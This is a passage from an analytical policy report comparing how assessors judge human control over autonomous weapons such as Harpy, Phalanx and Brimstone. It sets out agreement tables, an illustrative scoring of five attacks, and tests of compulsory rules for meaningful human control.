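The count covers nine assessors: Boulanin and Verbruggen; Amoroso and Tamburrini; Bode and Watts; Sari; CSIS; the British government; the US government; Stop Killer Robots, in its *FAQ Treaty Elements* (2020); and Scharre and Horowitz, who count once although they wrote two papers. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) classified weapons, and a paper by Horowitz and Scharre a month later judged how well people control them.

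A view of a weapon counts only if the assessor stated it about that weapon or a class that plainly includes it. Among assessors whose views count, agreement is the share who gave the most common answer.

On function, the question is whether the weapon, once active, can find and attack a target that nobody has individually chosen or approved. All four assessors who describe the Harpy say it can, as do all three who describe Brimstone's area-search mode and seven of the eight who describe Phalanx in automatic mode. The exception is Britain, which said in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release. If authorising release meant only switching the gun to automatic, all eight agree.

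In classifying the Harpy, three of four assessors call it autonomous or conclude that it selects its own targets. Bode and Watts are more guarded, calling it a "possible exception" to their statement that nobody has yet developed a fully autonomous weapon. All three assessors who label Brimstone's area-search mode use the word "autonomous" or "autonomy", although Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the mode a borderline case.

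Assessors disagree about Phalanx. The United States, Scharre and Horowitz, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat it, or its class, as autonomous. Boulanin and Verbruggen, Bode and Watts, and Stop Killer Robots prefer the terms "automatic" or "highly automated". Britain denies that Phalanx selects targets.

Five of the six assessors who judge the human role in Phalanx find it acceptable, and Bode and Watts dispute it. Only Amoroso and Tamburrini judge Brimstone's area-search mode, and they refuse to make an exception for it. None of the nine assessors names the original Harpy as acceptable or unacceptable.

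| Weapon | What it does | What to call it | Whether control is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | No verdicts |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | 7 of 8 (88%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Brimstone searching an area | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| All three weapons | 14 of 15 (93%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

As expected, assessors agree most on function, but they agree least on classification, not acceptability. Much of the disagreement about classification is over whether to call a weapon "automatic" or "autonomous". If the two terms count as the same answer, agreement on classification rises to 12 of 14 (86 per cent), the same as for acceptability.

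These figures rest on very few verdicts, and the one for acceptability overstates agreement because six of its seven verdicts concern Phalanx, which is probably the easiest of the three weapons to defend. Assessors may have avoided grading the Harpy because they cannot do so without knowing the mission. The assessors also did not all form their views independently. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for example, cite Horowitz and Scharre for the claim that nobody has disputed the lawfulness of some of these weapons.

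*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) examines the US requirements for human control and finds no agreement among academics on whether existing autonomous weapons meet them. Many argue that these weapons are not unlawful in themselves, though people could easily use them unlawfully.

### Has anyone tested agreement directly?

A better test would have several people independently score the same weapons, using the same facts and the same scale. Nobody appears to have published such a study. UNIDIR's exercises came closest, but its experts discussed fictional situations and did not score any real weapons. There is also no standard answer to compare scores against. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted definition or benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

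Research in other fields suggests what such a test might find. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far AI could automate work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks needed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for human involvement. The experts used the same scale, and the researchers had added extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together.

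In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched 60 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time. This is reassuring for computer security, where a one-level difference changes the overall result only slightly, but would be much less so for weapons. On the scale Amoroso and Tamburrini use, one level separates a supervised defence they accept from a fully autonomous weapon they reject.

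In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen proposed that diplomats discuss when the use of a loitering weapon becomes unacceptable as the complexity of the area, the loitering time and the operator's role during the search vary. Researchers could turn this exercise into a rating study by having each diplomat score every version privately before the discussion. The scores would show whether the diplomats disagreed about the weapon or had pictured different missions.

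### A worked example

The scores below are an illustration, and no assessor has published them. They apply the six common questions to five attacks, because a weapon's name alone does not supply enough information for an answer:

- A Harpy circles for hours over a region with a few towns, looking for enemy radars whose positions nobody knows.
- A Phalanx in automatic mode defends a warship against missiles. The crew knows about most of the aircraft nearby.
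- An aircrew has watched a parked pick-up truck carrying rockets for 20 minutes, and fires a laser-guided Brimstone at it.
- Another aircrew fires a Brimstone into a small patch of desert that it cannot see, where a patrol found enemy tanks an hour earlier.
- A drone pilot spots a civilian lorry that soldiers are using to carry ammunition, marks it from a kilometre away and then loses the radio link.

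A score of 2 means yes, 1 means partly and 0 means no. The last question uses Horowitz and Scharre's test, so the person accountable for the attack must also have had enough information.

| Question | Harpy | Phalanx, automatic | Brimstone, laser | Brimstone, area search | Drone, marked target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person fix the target type? | 2: listed radar signals | 2: limits on speed and path | 2: the crew chose the truck | 2: armoured vehicles | 2: the pilot chose the lorry |
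| Are there limits on area and duration? | 1: yes, but wide and long | 2: the gun stays on the ship and has a short reach | 2: one marked spot | 2: a small area and less than a minute | 2: one kilometre and 45 seconds |
| Does the user know what is likely to be there? | 0: nobody knows where the radar is | 1: most aircraft, but perhaps not all | 2: the crew is watching | 1: from a report an hour old | 1: the camera shows little around the lorry |
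| Does the user understand how the weapon reacts? | 2: it matches signals | 2: it makes three simple checks | 2: it follows the laser | 1: its error rate is unclear | 1: it may lose the lorry |
| Can someone stop it in time? | 0: no recall | 1: perhaps, within seconds | 1: if the crew moves the laser soon enough | 0: no recall | 0: the link has failed |
| Is someone answerable? | 1: a commander who knew little about the site | 2: the captain who chose automatic mode | 2: the crew | 1: a commander relying on an old report | 2: the pilot |
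| Total out of 12 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 8 |

The laser-guided Brimstone comes first and the Harpy last. The question about target type doesn't affect the order because all five attacks get full marks for it. It would matter for a weapon with a vaguer target profile, such as a drone that attacks anything that moves.

Adding up the scores also assumes that every question matters equally and that a good answer to one makes up for a bad answer to another. Many assessors would object to that, which is a reason to test what happens when one condition is compulsory.

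### Changing one rule at a time

**Someone must be able to stop the weapon after launch or activation.** Phalanx and the laser-guided Brimstone pass, and the other three fail. Phalanx passes only on a lenient reading. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the people supervising such defences may be unable to step in before the first mistaken attack. The supervisors can prevent further mistakes, and because they are beside the weapon, they can disable it by hand if its software fails.

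If a weapon may fly for at most one minute, within a small area that people have set, only the Harpy fails. Phalanx passes because its shells are in the air for seconds, but it would fail if the minute began when the crew switched the gun to automatic.

Scharre and Horowitz give a good reason for considering flight time. A missile that cannot search for long is wasted unless its users already know of a target, but users can launch a loitering weapon without knowing of one. Amoroso and Tamburrini also accept that Brimstone's crew must be convinced there are valid targets in the search area, but they still see a "missing link" because the missile, not the crew, selects which vehicle to hit.

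Fear of wasting a missile makes crews careful only about whether a tank is there. A crew could be right about the tank and still hit a bus that arrived after the patrol left. A short flight makes the area-search mode safer because other vehicles have less time to arrive, but it does not let anyone choose the target.

Suppose the criterion is that people must have time to deliberate, with at least ten minutes to think about what the weapon will attack and what harm it may do. The Harpy's users pass because they have had hours. Both Brimstone crews pass, one because it watched the truck and the other because it had the patrol's report. The drone pilot fails because the choice was hurried and made in flight. Phalanx fails because the missile appears only seconds before it would hit the ship.

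Both results are open to challenge. A ship's captain may have deliberated for days about when to use Phalanx's automatic mode, while the Harpy's users never thought about the particular radar it hits. Both weapons pass if the rule covers decisions about general use, and both fail if it covers the individual target. The Harpy does better than Phalanx only if the rule counts planning for the Harpy but not for Phalanx.

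The ICRC recommends that autonomous weapons, where nobody chooses the individual target, be used only against targets that are military by nature. Enemy radars, incoming missiles and tanks qualify. The pick-up truck and the lorry do not, because they are lawful targets only while soldiers use them for military purposes. The laser-guided Brimstone, which has the highest total, therefore fails this test, while the Harpy passes with the lowest. It would be perverse to apply the rule to the laser-guided Brimstone, since a person has looked at the truck and seen the rockets.

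| Compulsory rule | Harpy | Phalanx, automatic | Brimstone, laser | Brimstone, area search | Drone, marked target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can stop it after launch | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Less than a minute of flight in a small area | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ten minutes to deliberate | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Target is military by nature | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

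No weapon passes all four rules, and none fails all four. Phalanx and the Harpy rank in one order under the first two rules and in the opposite order under the deliberation rule. Brimstone in area-search mode passes three of the four, although it is the only one of these weapons that a named assessor has refused to accept in a particular mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini's main objection is about whether a person chose the individual target, which none of the four rules covers. Phalanx would also fail a rule requiring this, and they accept it only through an exception for defensive weapons.

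### The weapon or the attack?

Changing the mission can affect the total as much as changing the weapon. If the Harpy's users send it over an uninhabited island for ten minutes, its limits are tight, the users know that no civilians are there, and the commander has enough information to answer for the attack. Its total then rises from 6 to 10, the same as Phalanx's.

Most of the published criteria judge a weapon in a particular use. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* sets criteria for judging whether a weapon is appropriate for a particular attack, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would write their exceptions for specific models in specific uses. Sorting weapons into "controlled" and "uncontrolled" would therefore misapply their criteria. A few answers do depend only on the weapon, however. For example, the original Harpy cannot be recalled on any mission.

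Thresholds are a bigger weakness. The one-minute limit in the example is arbitrary, and at 30 seconds the marked-target drone would also fail. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a fully autonomous attack if its area and duration were so limited that the targeting decisions were "entirely and reliably traceable to human operators". They don't say how many minutes or kilometres that allows. Horowitz and Scharre criticise "arbitrary" standards for how much a person must know, but their own standard, "sufficient" information, would still let two assessors disagree about any real case.

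### Can advance limits replace supervision?

The dispute over Phalanx is largely about whether strict limits set beforehand can make up for weak supervision. Stop Killer Robots relied heavily on such limits when it accepted the gun, although it also mentioned the human override. Boulanin and colleagues take a middle position. They normally want both limits and supervision, but they let strict limits make up for weaker supervision.

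Bode and Watts divide human control into the technical limits on a weapon, the conditions in which people use it, and the interaction between person and machine when the weapon selects a target. They argue that the first two should not outweigh the third. By this standard, a gun whose supervisor has no time to think lacks adequate human control, even if it has a narrow target profile and is used over an empty sea.

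In the worked example, Phalanx comes second when the points simply add up, but it probably fails if the supervisor must have a real chance to stop a mistaken shot. Assessors could reach these different results while agreeing on all the facts.

Limits and supervision also prevent different mistakes, so neither fully replaces the other. A minimum target speed always stops Phalanx from firing at a slow helicopter, even when the crew is tired. It does not protect a friendly jet that fits the gun's target profile, but a supervisor might recognise the jet given enough warning.

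### Is a rule that Phalanx fails too strict?

Horowitz and Scharre argue that a definition of human control is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces use without controversy. States would not adopt it, and it would probably miss what is new about future weapons, since Phalanx has been in use for decades and is not what worries people. The moral objection is that a ship's crew cannot approve each shot at a salvo of fast missiles, so requiring approval could get sailors killed while protecting very few civilians.

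This argument has influenced the criteria themselves. Horowitz and Scharre drew their three conditions partly from how people use weapons today. Scharre and Horowitz began looking for a definition with the understanding that autonomous weapons, whatever the term covers, "generally do not exist today". The ICRC also looked to existing weapons for guidance on limits, though it didn't assume that all of them were acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini see it as a drawback of the strictest proposals that they could ban Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS, and suggest that exempting such weapons could ease diplomatic opposition to a treaty.

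Assessors partly fitted the criteria to weapons that they or others already accepted. The criteria still have some value, because the reasons for the exception for defensive weapons would apply equally to a gun nobody has built yet. A rule that listed Phalanx by name would be much harder to defend. But when Phalanx passes a test that assessors designed with such weapons in mind, that is only weak evidence that people control it.

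Bode and Watts reply that long use has lowered the standard by making a smaller human role seem normal. If they are right, the lack of controversy that Horowitz and Scharre rely on may show only that few people had looked closely.

The RAF's experience with Brimstone also makes it harder to class a weapon as simply "accepted". The RAF found the radar-only version unsuitable for Afghanistan but later fired it in Libya. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude from the Afghan case that even the main users of such weapons dispute whether offensive autonomy is acceptable.

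Long use can show that a weapon is reliable, that its owners trust it and, if somebody has kept proper records, that it rarely harms bystanders. None of this establishes that a person could have stopped a mistaken shot, because the good record might be due to the target profile, the surroundings or luck. A navy may still have good reasons to keep a gun whose individual shots nobody can veto. It would be more honest to call Phalanx an acceptable weapon with weak control over each shot than to broaden the meaning of "control" until Phalanx qualifies.

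To make such reasoning explicit, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states could be required to tell one another which weapons they want to use with less human control than the default, and which exception they think applies. A navy would then have to justify using Phalanx in automatic mode by explaining where and against what it uses the gun, and could not justify it by the fact that it has owned the gun since 1980.
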